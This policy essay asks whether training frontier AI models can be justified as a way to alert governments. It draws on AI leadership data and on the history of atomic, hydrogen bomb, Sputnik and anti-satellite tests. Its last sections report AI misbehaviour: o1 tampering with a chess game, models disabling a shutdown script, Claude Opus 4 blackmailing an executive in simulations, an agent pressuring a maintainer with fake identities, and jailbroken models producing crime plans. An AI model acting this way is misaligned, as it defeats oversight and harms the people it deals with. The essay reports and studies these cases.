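Rivals were already close in any case. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each.

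The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times. But Epoch counted every change in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. Judging by the dates, three of the six longest leads (o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) ended when OpenAI released a better model. Some new leaders were also ahead by less than the margin of error. The ranking leaves out Mythos Preview, the restricted model that alarmed officials most, because it has no score on the index.

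Even with these reservations, the leading developers are now close in capability, which is dangerous in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A careful developer who demonstrates a model therefore can't expect to stay far ahead of its nearest competitor for long. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones (Epoch AI).

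### Would someone else have built these models anyway?

Hao thinks OpenAI's approach was far from inevitable. She concludes that it required OpenAI's billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, and that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put money into scaling without reservation until after ChatGPT. Nadella's testimony that Microsoft backed OpenAI when other potential investors had declined fits this account, though he had a reason to stress the risk, since he was defending a very profitable deal in court.

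On the other hand, much of the necessary knowledge came from elsewhere. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. That same year, Baidu's researchers published evidence that a model's error falls predictably as its training data grows, more than two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Several companies were also quickly increasing the size of their models.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
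|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

A rough calculation gives an idea of how far OpenAI was ahead. Leaving out OpenAI's own models, the largest model in the table grew 50-fold in the 16 months between BERT and Turing-NLG, so its size doubled every

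$$\frac{16}{\log_2 50}\approx2.8\ \text{months}$$

Growing from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters takes about 3.4 doublings, or nine and a half months on that trend. Another company would then have reached GPT-3's size around the end of November 2020, six months after OpenAI.

Hao could reasonably reject this calculation. Training costs rise with size, so the trend would have continued only if other companies had kept approving much bigger budgets, and she denies that they would have. GPT-2 had also influenced the trend. For example, Nvidia built its model after OpenAI had shown that a larger model worked. And a model of the same size may be much less capable.

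Someone else would very likely have built large language models at some point. Google had the design, the chips and the researchers, and by 2018 it was already training language models. It had more reason than almost anyone to continue, because better language models improve search. For nobody to have scaled them up, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the rest would all have had to ignore a method whose results kept improving.

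Hao's case is stronger on when other labs would have built models like GPT-3, where the evidence concerns budgets and executives. Google held back LaMDA, Meta's leaders turned their researchers down, and, by her account, Chinese teams couldn't have raised the money. The speed with which others copied GPT-3 is limited evidence about timing. DeepMind produced a better model within seven months, so it must already have had most of what it needed. But it had also read OpenAI's paper by then, so those seven months can't show how long it would have taken alone.

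PaLM has the same weakness, because Google trained it after seeing GPT-3. The best evidence of what companies would have done without OpenAI has to come from before 2019, and it consists mostly of small models and good ideas. That evidence fits a delay of several months, or the few years that Remmelt Ellen guessed for a product like ChatGPT. The longer estimate is more plausible for the product than for the model, since a company can build a chatbot and then choose not to release it for years.

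In the formula $pg>a$, the acceleration $a$ should include only what a demonstration to officials would have caused. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and shown it to officials, without publishing the paper or selling access. DeepMind would still have had Irving's memo, and rumours would probably have spread, but rivals wouldn't have had the recipe or the publicity that Cottier found important. Nor would the release of ChatGPT have alarmed them. However, OpenAI would have had no income from the model, which its main investor had funded in the hope of products.

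## What happened when weapons and space tests were meant to shock governments?

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic explosion, some of the American scientists who had worked on the bomb were arguing about how to reveal it to the world. A few wanted to demonstrate it to other governments in a desert or on an island. Others thought destroying a city would be a more convincing warning. Their dispute is the closest precedent for the argument for alerting governments with a working AI system, and later events give some evidence about who was right.

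Most of the nuclear and space tests that followed were meant to find out whether a design worked or to impress a rival, and alarming governments was a side effect. The alarm usually sped up a race within weeks or months, but governments took years to show restraint.

### What the scientists proposed in 1945

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, had a laboratory at the University of Chicago. On 11 June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck finished a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. One of its seven members was Leo Szilard, who had got the bomb project started. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed in *The Franck Report* that the bomb be exploded in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then tell the world that it had the weapon, had not used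 it, and would give it up if other countries joined in supervising the technology.

The Franck Report proposed a demonstration of the atomic bomb mainly to bring about international control, with ending the war as a secondary aim. It accepted that the bomb might be used on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public agreed, perhaps after an ultimatum.

But Franck and colleagues made the proposal conditional. If international control looked unlikely, they thought even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake. They expected the arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States would do better to delay the demonstration while it extended its lead. Until then, rivals would have to spend money reluctantly, on guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work". Much later, Bostrom described the risk of revealing such knowledge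 as an information hazard. In terms of the earlier formula $pg>a$, their argument was against any demonstration when $p$ is small.

They also gave reasons why waiting might fail. Congress might not pay for more research without a demonstration, enough information might leak for other countries to start their own work, and secrecy might make those countries more suspicious.

The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

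Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. The physicist Arthur Compton passed the report on, and Stimson asked four leading scientists for their view, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). They were Compton himself, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

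Compton, Lawrence and colleagues replied on 16 June 1945 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. This didn't answer the Franck committee's main argument, which was about what would happen after the war. They did suggest telling Britain, Russia, France and China, before the weapons were used, that the United States had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, and inviting ideas about cooperation. That would have alerted four governments without a demonstration.

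The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, agreed with the panel on 21 June. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, records that the committee also wanted President Truman to mention the weapon to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference. On 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force but didn't say it was atomic, which Stalin already knew from his spies.

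There were also practical objections to a demonstration, since the bomb might fail in front of the audience and the United States had very few bombs. But the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the project's scientists worked hard on making the bomb deadlier and did no technical work on how to demonstrate it (Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*). This is partly why the panel couldn't propose a convincing demonstration.

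### Hiroshima as a warning

Szilard asked Edward Teller, who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, to oppose using the atomic bomb without warning. Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that the only hope lay in telling the public what the scientists had made, so that people might see they couldn't survive another war, and that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing."

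Versions of the letter differ in date and wording. One published text is dated 4 July, but Wellerstein dates the copy in Oppenheimer's papers to 2 July. In his transcription, Teller promises to "keep working" if Szilard convinces him that the moral objections are valid. The other text has "quit working", which is the only reading that makes sense, since Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.

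Teller wanted to alert people by using the bomb, but he told Szilard that he had worked on it because the problems interested him. Half a century later he changed his mind about a demonstration, and wrote in his memoirs that the scientists should have worked out how to show the bomb over Tokyo and given Truman the plan.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the project, seems to have reasoned much as Teller did. Conant had advised that the bomb must be used. In February 1947 Stimson wrote to the broadcaster Raymond Gram Swing that Conant had told him one of his main reasons was that only its use could awaken the world to the need to abolish war.

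This evidence is second-hand and dates from 18 months after the bombing, when critics had started to question it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Stimson on the Bomb*, Conant himself urged Stimson to answer them. Stimson (1947) did so that same month in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in Harper's Magazine. The article defended the bombing as the way to end the war without a terrible invasion, and left out Conant's hope of waking the world. Conant also gave the military argument in public. The Harvard Crimson reported that he based a talk on Stimson's article and then called for international control of nuclear fuels, with inspection of uranium mines.

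Still, Conant probably didn't invent the reason afterwards. The panel's reply of June 1945 mentions scientists who expected military use to improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. Compton and his colleagues on the panel said they were closer to this view than to the Franck committee's. Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror*, an extract from a biography of Conant, also describes how his foreboding grew from the first test onwards.

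Some of the people who advised using the bomb hoped it would alarm the world into making peace, but nothing in these documents suggests that anyone built it for that purpose. Franck and colleagues wrote that the main motive for building it had been fear of a German bomb.

### Stalin's response and the failure of international control

The bombing of Hiroshima alerted Stalin at once. The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943, and its spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied detailed reports on the American one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and gave it first claim on the country's resources.

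The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb, argues that Stalin didn't grasp the bomb's importance until Hiroshima. If he is right, this strongly supports the premise that a working system persuades a government when reports don't, because Stalin had good information for years and acted on it fully only after the bombing. But he responded by building a bomb of his own, and Holloway doubts that a friendlier American approach would have stopped him from wanting one.

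Stimson, who had recommended using the bomb, soon worried about what it would do to relations with Moscow. On 11 September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he urged a direct approach to the Soviets. He warned that they would otherwise begin "feverish activity" of their own in a secret arms race, which might already be under way. Szilard, who had opposed using the bomb, made a similar complaint in *Letter to Stalin*, published in 1947, writing that its use had made a settlement "more difficult".

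The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946) was the first detailed plan for control, published seven months after Hiroshima. It is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired its expert board. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind it. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep only the safer activities, so inspectors who found a national plant enriching uranium would know at once that it was illegal.

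The order of events was the main difficulty. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages, starting with what other countries needed to judge whether the plan could work. It would keep its bombs until the authority was running, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen to present the American plan, made it harder to accept. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that countries which broke the rules must face certain punishment, which no great power could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the weapons before settling the controls. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan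 could go no further without Soviet agreement.

Historians disagree about whether Baruch's additions mattered. Stalin was already building a bomb and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the country, so the plan might have failed even without them. Truman also wasn't willing to give up the bomb first.

### Bikini, where other governments came to watch

In July 1946, while the commission was debating, the United States set off atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, a remote site in the Pacific, before foreign observers, two of them Soviet. The event resembled the demonstration the Franck committee had imagined, but it came after Hiroshima, and the United States wasn't offering to renounce anything. The American armed forces wanted to learn what atomic bombs did to ships, and had anchored more than 90 ships in the lagoon.

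The first bomb missed its aiming point by several hundred metres and sank only five ships. William Laurence, the New York Times reporter who had covered the atomic bomb since the first test, wrote that the awe people felt before Bikini had largely given way to relief. The second bomb, set off underwater, sprayed the fleet with so much radioactive water that the navy could not clean most of the ships and cancelled a third test. The contamination was the more important warning, but it was much less visible than a sinking battleship and made a smaller impression on the public.

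Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, said the tests undermined belief in American talk of disarmament. Franck and colleagues had meant a demonstration to prove good faith, but without the offer it looked like a threat.

It is harder to judge whether the bombing of Hiroshima did what Conant hoped. It didn't lead governments to abolish war, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests outside Antarctica came almost 18 years later. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, which grew from revulsion at what the bombs had done. If nobody had seen a destroyed city in 1945, leaders might have been more willing to use much larger bombs in Korea a few years later. No one can test this, and if the bombings did serve as a warning, they did so by killing well over 100,000 people.

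### The test that Oppenheimer's panel wanted to postpone

In 1952, seven years after Hiroshima, advisers argued over whether to hold back a hydrogen bomb demonstration that the United States had already scheduled. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Truman had announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on one, and less than four weeks later the Soviet government ordered its own physicists to develop a design. It already had an atomic bomb, so the announcement was enough to make it join the race before any American hydrogen bomb had exploded.

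In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, the wartime science chief Vannevar Bush, and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the panel's five members. McGeorge Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, was the secretary. The panel asked the government to postpone the first full test of the hydrogen bomb, which was due on 1 November.

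The panel argued that the test would be a point of no return. Before it, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree not to test hydrogen bombs. The agreement would need no inspectors, since an explosion of that size would be detectable from far outside the country, and no general would rely on an untested weapon. After the test, the Soviets would feel bound to match it. They would also know that a hydrogen bomb worked, and might learn something about the design from radioactive debris in the air. The test would also fall three days before a presidential election, so the next president would have to deal with the consequences of a decision he hadn't made.

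At the panel's June meeting, one guest argued that events mattered more than proposals, according to the minutes Bundy forwarded with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952).

The National Security Council rejected the postponement in October, and the test went ahead on schedule. It yielded 10.4 megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island of Elugelab. The government did not want it to shock anyone. According to FAS, an association of scientists that grew out of the bomb project, officials called a hurried press conference late on Sunday afternoon, 16 November, and handed out three paragraphs. These said only that the programme had included experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research.

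Bundy later thought the two governments might have missed a great opportunity. He noted in The New York Review of Books that neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to going ahead. He partly blamed secrecy, because so few people took part in the American debate and they couldn't discuss even what the United States didn't yet know how to do.

Evidence that later came out of Russia makes the opportunity for a test ban in 1952 look smaller. Soviet physicists were already well advanced on their own design, which they tested in August 1953, and by their account they learned nothing useful from the American debris. Andrei Sakharov, who did much to invent the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the 1953 design was limited. The Soviets didn't test a two-stage bomb, which can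 be made almost arbitrarily large, until November 1955, and a ban agreed in 1952 might have prevented that test. The panel's opponents could reply that nobody had any evidence Stalin would agree to one.

### How an accident led to the test ban

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb small enough for an aeroplane to carry. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September.

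The reaction was stronger than any deliberate display had produced. Time's *The Road Beyond Elugelab* reported that 130 Labour members of the British Parliament had signed a petition asking their government to help prevent any more thermonuclear explosions, and that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for an end to the tests. Time also quoted Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and now edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that no sane person should consider atomic retaliation a rational answer to almost any situation.

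The alarm led officials in Washington to consider a moratorium on tests, but they had rejected the idea by the summer. That October a senior British diplomat suggested to the Americans that the West could propose one anyway, arguing that the Soviets were sure to refuse and the offer would make good propaganda.

The Bravo accident was not meant to warn governments, and the nuclear powers tested more in the following years. Public fear of fallout kept attention on testing, and in the autumn of 1958, four years and eight months after Bravo, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated in Geneva.

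The pause lasted less than three years. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) covers this period from the American side. Bundy, by then President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the plan for the talks in August 1961 in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. The chief American negotiator would return to Geneva for about a week to make one last effort, and if he failed, Kennedy would announce that no workable treaty was possible. At the end of August the Soviets announced that they would resume testing, and in October they set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

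Khrushchev meant the Tsar Bomba to impress other governments. He announced it in advance, and it was too big to be a practical weapon. The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere six months after the Soviet test.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev more than any test had, and it probably led to the treaty that finally followed. The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, more than nine years after Bravo. It banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree how many inspections a year each should allow to check whether a tremor was an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three.

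The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which the public had feared since 1954, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and France and China refused to sign.

### Sputnik

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced that the country had tested a missile able to reach any part of the world. Many people in the West doubted it. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, a metal ball weighing 84 kilograms, into orbit. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal as it passed overhead, and within days the missile seemed real. This may be the cleanest historical comparison between a claim and a demonstration, because both involved the same type of rocket and they came less than six weeks apart.

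Sergei Korolev, who designed the rocket that launched Sputnik, wanted to put a satellite in orbit before the Americans did. Both countries had said they would launch one for an international year of geophysical research. Alarming Washington was not the main purpose. Pravda's first report was brief, and Khrushchev realized how to exploit the launch only when he saw the reaction abroad.

President Eisenhower was less impressed by Sputnik than the public was. Spy planes had given him a fair idea of Soviet missile work. Four days after the launch, an official told him that the Soviets might have done him a favour, because Sputnik had crossed other countries without permission, which made it easier for American spy satellites to do the same.

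Congress and the press wanted a response all the same, and they got one quickly.

- In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA.
- In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, less than ten months after Sputnik.
- In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put about a billion dollars into student loans and the teaching of science and languages.

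By 1966 NASA was spending almost $6 billion a year, more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. No other demonstration in this history led a government to add so much spending and so many new institutions so quickly.

The government also drew a false conclusion from Sputnik. The launch showed that the Soviets could build a large rocket, but people tend to read a successful launch as evidence of how much the other side has. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American politicians, including Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but they had about four. By then the United States had committed itself to a large missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

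Governments took much longer to agree on limits in space. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature in January 1967, more than nine years after Sputnik.

### Explosions and debris in orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The military wanted to know how such an explosion would affect radar, communications and incoming missiles. The explosion knocked out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and filled part of near-Earth space with fast electrons. Over the following months the electrons disabled at least six satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

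The United States damaged its own satellites and an ally's with a single nuclear test, Starfish. The test ban, which covers space, followed 13 months later, but diplomats had been working on it since 1958 and Starfish was one reason among several. The Outer Space Treaty then banned nuclear weapons from orbit when neither superpower had any there or much wanted them. It doesn't forbid missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, and it has no provision on destroying satellites with conventional weapons.

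On 11 January 2007, China hit one of its own old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of about 860 kilometres. The collision created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. The government did not confirm the test until 12 days later. It probably wanted both to try the weapon and to show the American armed forces, which depend on satellites, that it had one.

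Thirteen months afterwards, the United States shot down one of its own failing spy satellites. It said the fuel on board was dangerous, but the shot also showed that a missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite. India shot down a satellite on 27 March 2019, openly as a demonstration. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the result on television and said India had joined the United States, Russia and China as a space power. India chose a target in low orbit, and most of the debris burned up within months. Russia destroyed an old satellite on 15 November 2021, creating about 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked capsules.

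In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, by 155 votes to 9, calling on all countries to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution isn't binding. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the promise.

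### How long restraint took

The delays run from the event to the first limit that covered the same activity.

| Event | Main purpose | First reaction | First limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | To end the war | Soviet crash programme, after 2 weeks | Testing pause after 13 years, treaty after 18 |
| First hydrogen bomb, 1952 | To test a design | A Soviet programme already under way carried on | Testing pause after 6 years |
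| Castle Bravo, 1954 | To test a usable weapon | Protests, and more tests | Testing pause after 4 years 8 months, treaty after 9 years 5 months |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Science and prestige | New US agencies, within 10 months | Treaty after 9 years 4 months |
| Starfish Prime, 1962 | To study the effects | More high-altitude tests that autumn | Treaty after 13 months |
| Chinese anti-satellite test, 2007 | To try a weapon and deter | US shot, after 13 months | Voluntary US promise after 15 years |
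| Russian anti-satellite test, 2021 | To try a weapon and deter | US and allied protests | Voluntary US promise after 5 months |

In every case except the last, competition either came before restraint or continued without it. The two short delays are misleading because the work that led to restraint had begun years earlier. Negotiators had spent nearly four years on the test ban before Starfish, and the United States had been worrying about debris since 2007. It had already shown that it could hit a satellite, so it gave up little by promising to stop testing.

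The limits that governments did accept were also ones that other countries could check from outside. Aircraft can collect fallout, and radar can track debris. The Americans and Soviets failed to agree on underground nuclear tests, the one kind that was hard to distinguish from an earthquake.

### What AI authors take from these cases

Writers on AI have mostly looked to this history for ideas about international control, although the race models use the bomb and Sputnik as examples. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That agency opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and at first mainly promoted civilian nuclear power.

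The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made the most careful comparison in 2021, when they studied the Baruch plan for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people see a mortal danger, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. The British diplomat's 1954 suggestion is a good example. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that secrecy probably did harm, and that technical experts could be very influential if they understood politics. The Franck committee forecast the arms race better but couldn't get a meeting with Stimson.

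The comparison fails in one important respect, because in 1945 the American government already owned the bomb, paid everyone who had built it and could forbid them to talk. Its officials didn't need a demonstration to believe in the bomb, so a demonstration could alert only foreign governments, which had every reason to respond by building their own. An AI company that shows a model to its own government is alerting an authority that could regulate it. This is an advantage over 1945, at least as long as the government doesn't think it is in a race with another country.

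Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. Nobody sold atomic bombs to the public, so a successful test didn't bring in customers whose money paid for the next one. Bombs also need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, while a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Governments can also detect a nuclear explosion without the testing country's cooperation. The United States detected the first Soviet test within days from dust that an aircraft had collected over the Pacific. Foreign governments can find a large data centre by satellite, but they can't see what the models inside it can do.

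## Can governments be alerted without building a stronger model?

Showing officials what AI can do doesn't require training a new model. Non-profits, universities and government institutes have done it with models built by others, and some people have warned officials with only a written scenario. If these methods alert governments about as well as a new frontier model would, alerting governments is not a reason to train one.

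Borrowing an existing model hardly helps anyone's rivals, so it brings the danger forward by very little. In the formula $pg>a$, this means that $a$, the time by which the danger is brought forward, is close to zero, and even a small chance that officials listen ($p$) is enough to justify the attempt. It is less clear how much sooner officials would notice the danger ($g$), because a model they can already buy may not frighten them.

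### Demonstrations with models anyone can get

Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the non-profit CivAI after ChatGPT came out. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, in May 2025 they used public tools and personal details from the web to show legislative staff in California how a criminal could write scam emails, fake compromising pictures and invent news stories with AI. State Assembly member Josh Lowenthal let them clone his face and voice, and called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers".

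CivAI has also presented to staff at NIST and to a group of legislators from several states. It doesn't recommend policies, which makes it hard to trace any law to its work. Lowenthal already sat on the privacy committee, and 25 states had passed laws on election deepfakes by then, so CivAI was often showing legislators a danger they had begun to act on.

In February 2025 research groups from 14 universities gave a similar exhibition in a House office building. The organizers described it in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed viruses and faked people's voices. The organizers were confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate, but Congress still hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI.

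NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska funded by the Department of Homeland Security, drew the strongest reactions with its demonstrations in 2026. Its researchers used "abliterated" models, whose mechanism for refusing harmful requests has been disabled. Anyone can download these models and run them on a private computer. NCITE counts more than 5,000 of them and says none existed in 2023.

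On 22 April, members of the House typed requests for help with violent crimes into jailbroken AI models and got detailed answers. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report, in which the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, recalled getting a plan for kidnapping a member of Congress in under three seconds. The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September to give a demonstration for all of Congress. Representative Don Bacon first learned that these models existed at that event, according to NCITE (2026). Pedro Allende, a senior official at the department, said that typing in a request oneself was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department funds the research, so he had some interest in praising it.

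The second invitation is better evidence of an effect than the quotations, because committees have little time to spare. But the April session took place 15 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when Congress was already hearing a lot about dangerous AI. Legislators also couldn't tell whether the plans on the screen would have worked. A detailed plan with a fatal mistake looks just as frightening as one that would work, so this kind of demonstration can alarm people without showing them how large the danger is.

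These demonstrations all concerned criminals using AI. Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, studies the risk that people will lose control of AI. In one experiment, its researchers had OpenAI's o1 play chess against a much stronger program, and o1 sometimes tried to win by altering the recorded board position or disabling its opponent. In another, some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when the researchers had told them not to.

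*Help keep AI under human control* reports that Palisade Research briefed dozens of policymakers in a year, and that Representative Scott Perry cited its findings by name in a House hearing. The document is Palisade's own appeal for donations, so the briefings are hard to check, though Perry spoke in public. Palisade also found that officials valued its explanations of other people's existing work, such as METR's charts, because many central results had never reached Washington.

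### An experiment designed for policymakers

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and several competitors' models did so nearly as often. *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's paper on the tests, stresses that they were controlled simulations and that the company had seen no such behaviour in real use.

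A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the study was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is the plainest statement of the alerting motive by anyone at a frontier developer. The speaker is anonymous and was explaining the study afterwards. More importantly, the remark gives a reason for running an experiment, not for training the models, which Anthropic and its competitors had already done for other purposes.

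Critics can object that an experiment designed to shock people was set up to produce its result. In this one, the designers gave the model a threat, a secret and very few other ways to respond. Such results can also go out of date. Anthropic later wrote new training data to remove the behaviour, and TNW (2026) reported the company's claim that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the test. An official who sees only the score can't tell whether the models have become safer in general or have learned to behave well in situations like this one.

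### Tests by a government institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives officials evidence that doesn't come from a company or a campaign group. Its best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model is allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

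AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. No earlier model had finished it. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

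A test scored step by step can give a warning before any model passes it, since a model already on sale could get halfway through the attack. AISI published results for seven models on this simulation and another one in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nobody is known to have called an urgent meeting about the results. This supports the view that only a stronger model will alert governments.

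The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the original Mythos Preview, so within weeks AISI could have given much the same warning with another company's model.

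After the April tests, two British ministers wrote a non-binding open letter urging businesses to improve their basic security, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

In the summer, AISI found by chance during a routine test that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented online identities to pressure the person who ran it. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so a test meant to measure a danger had exposed real people to it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, afterwards defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out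 a law.

### Written scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. Producing the story required forecasts and some test readers, whom Palisade helped find, but no new model.

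The following month Vice-President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario. Few demonstrations have reached anyone so senior. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Fiction has occasionally done more. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his most senior general whether it could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that the question led to a directive on computer security, which Reagan signed 15 months later. Reagan had officials who could check whether the film was realistic, and he could give orders to the agencies that needed to act.

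### What is known about changing legislators' minds

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a live AI demonstration changes legislators' views more than an expert, a constituent or an incident does. The evidence for demonstrations comes from people who had usually chosen to attend. They gave their views on the day, and nobody has reported asking them again six months later.

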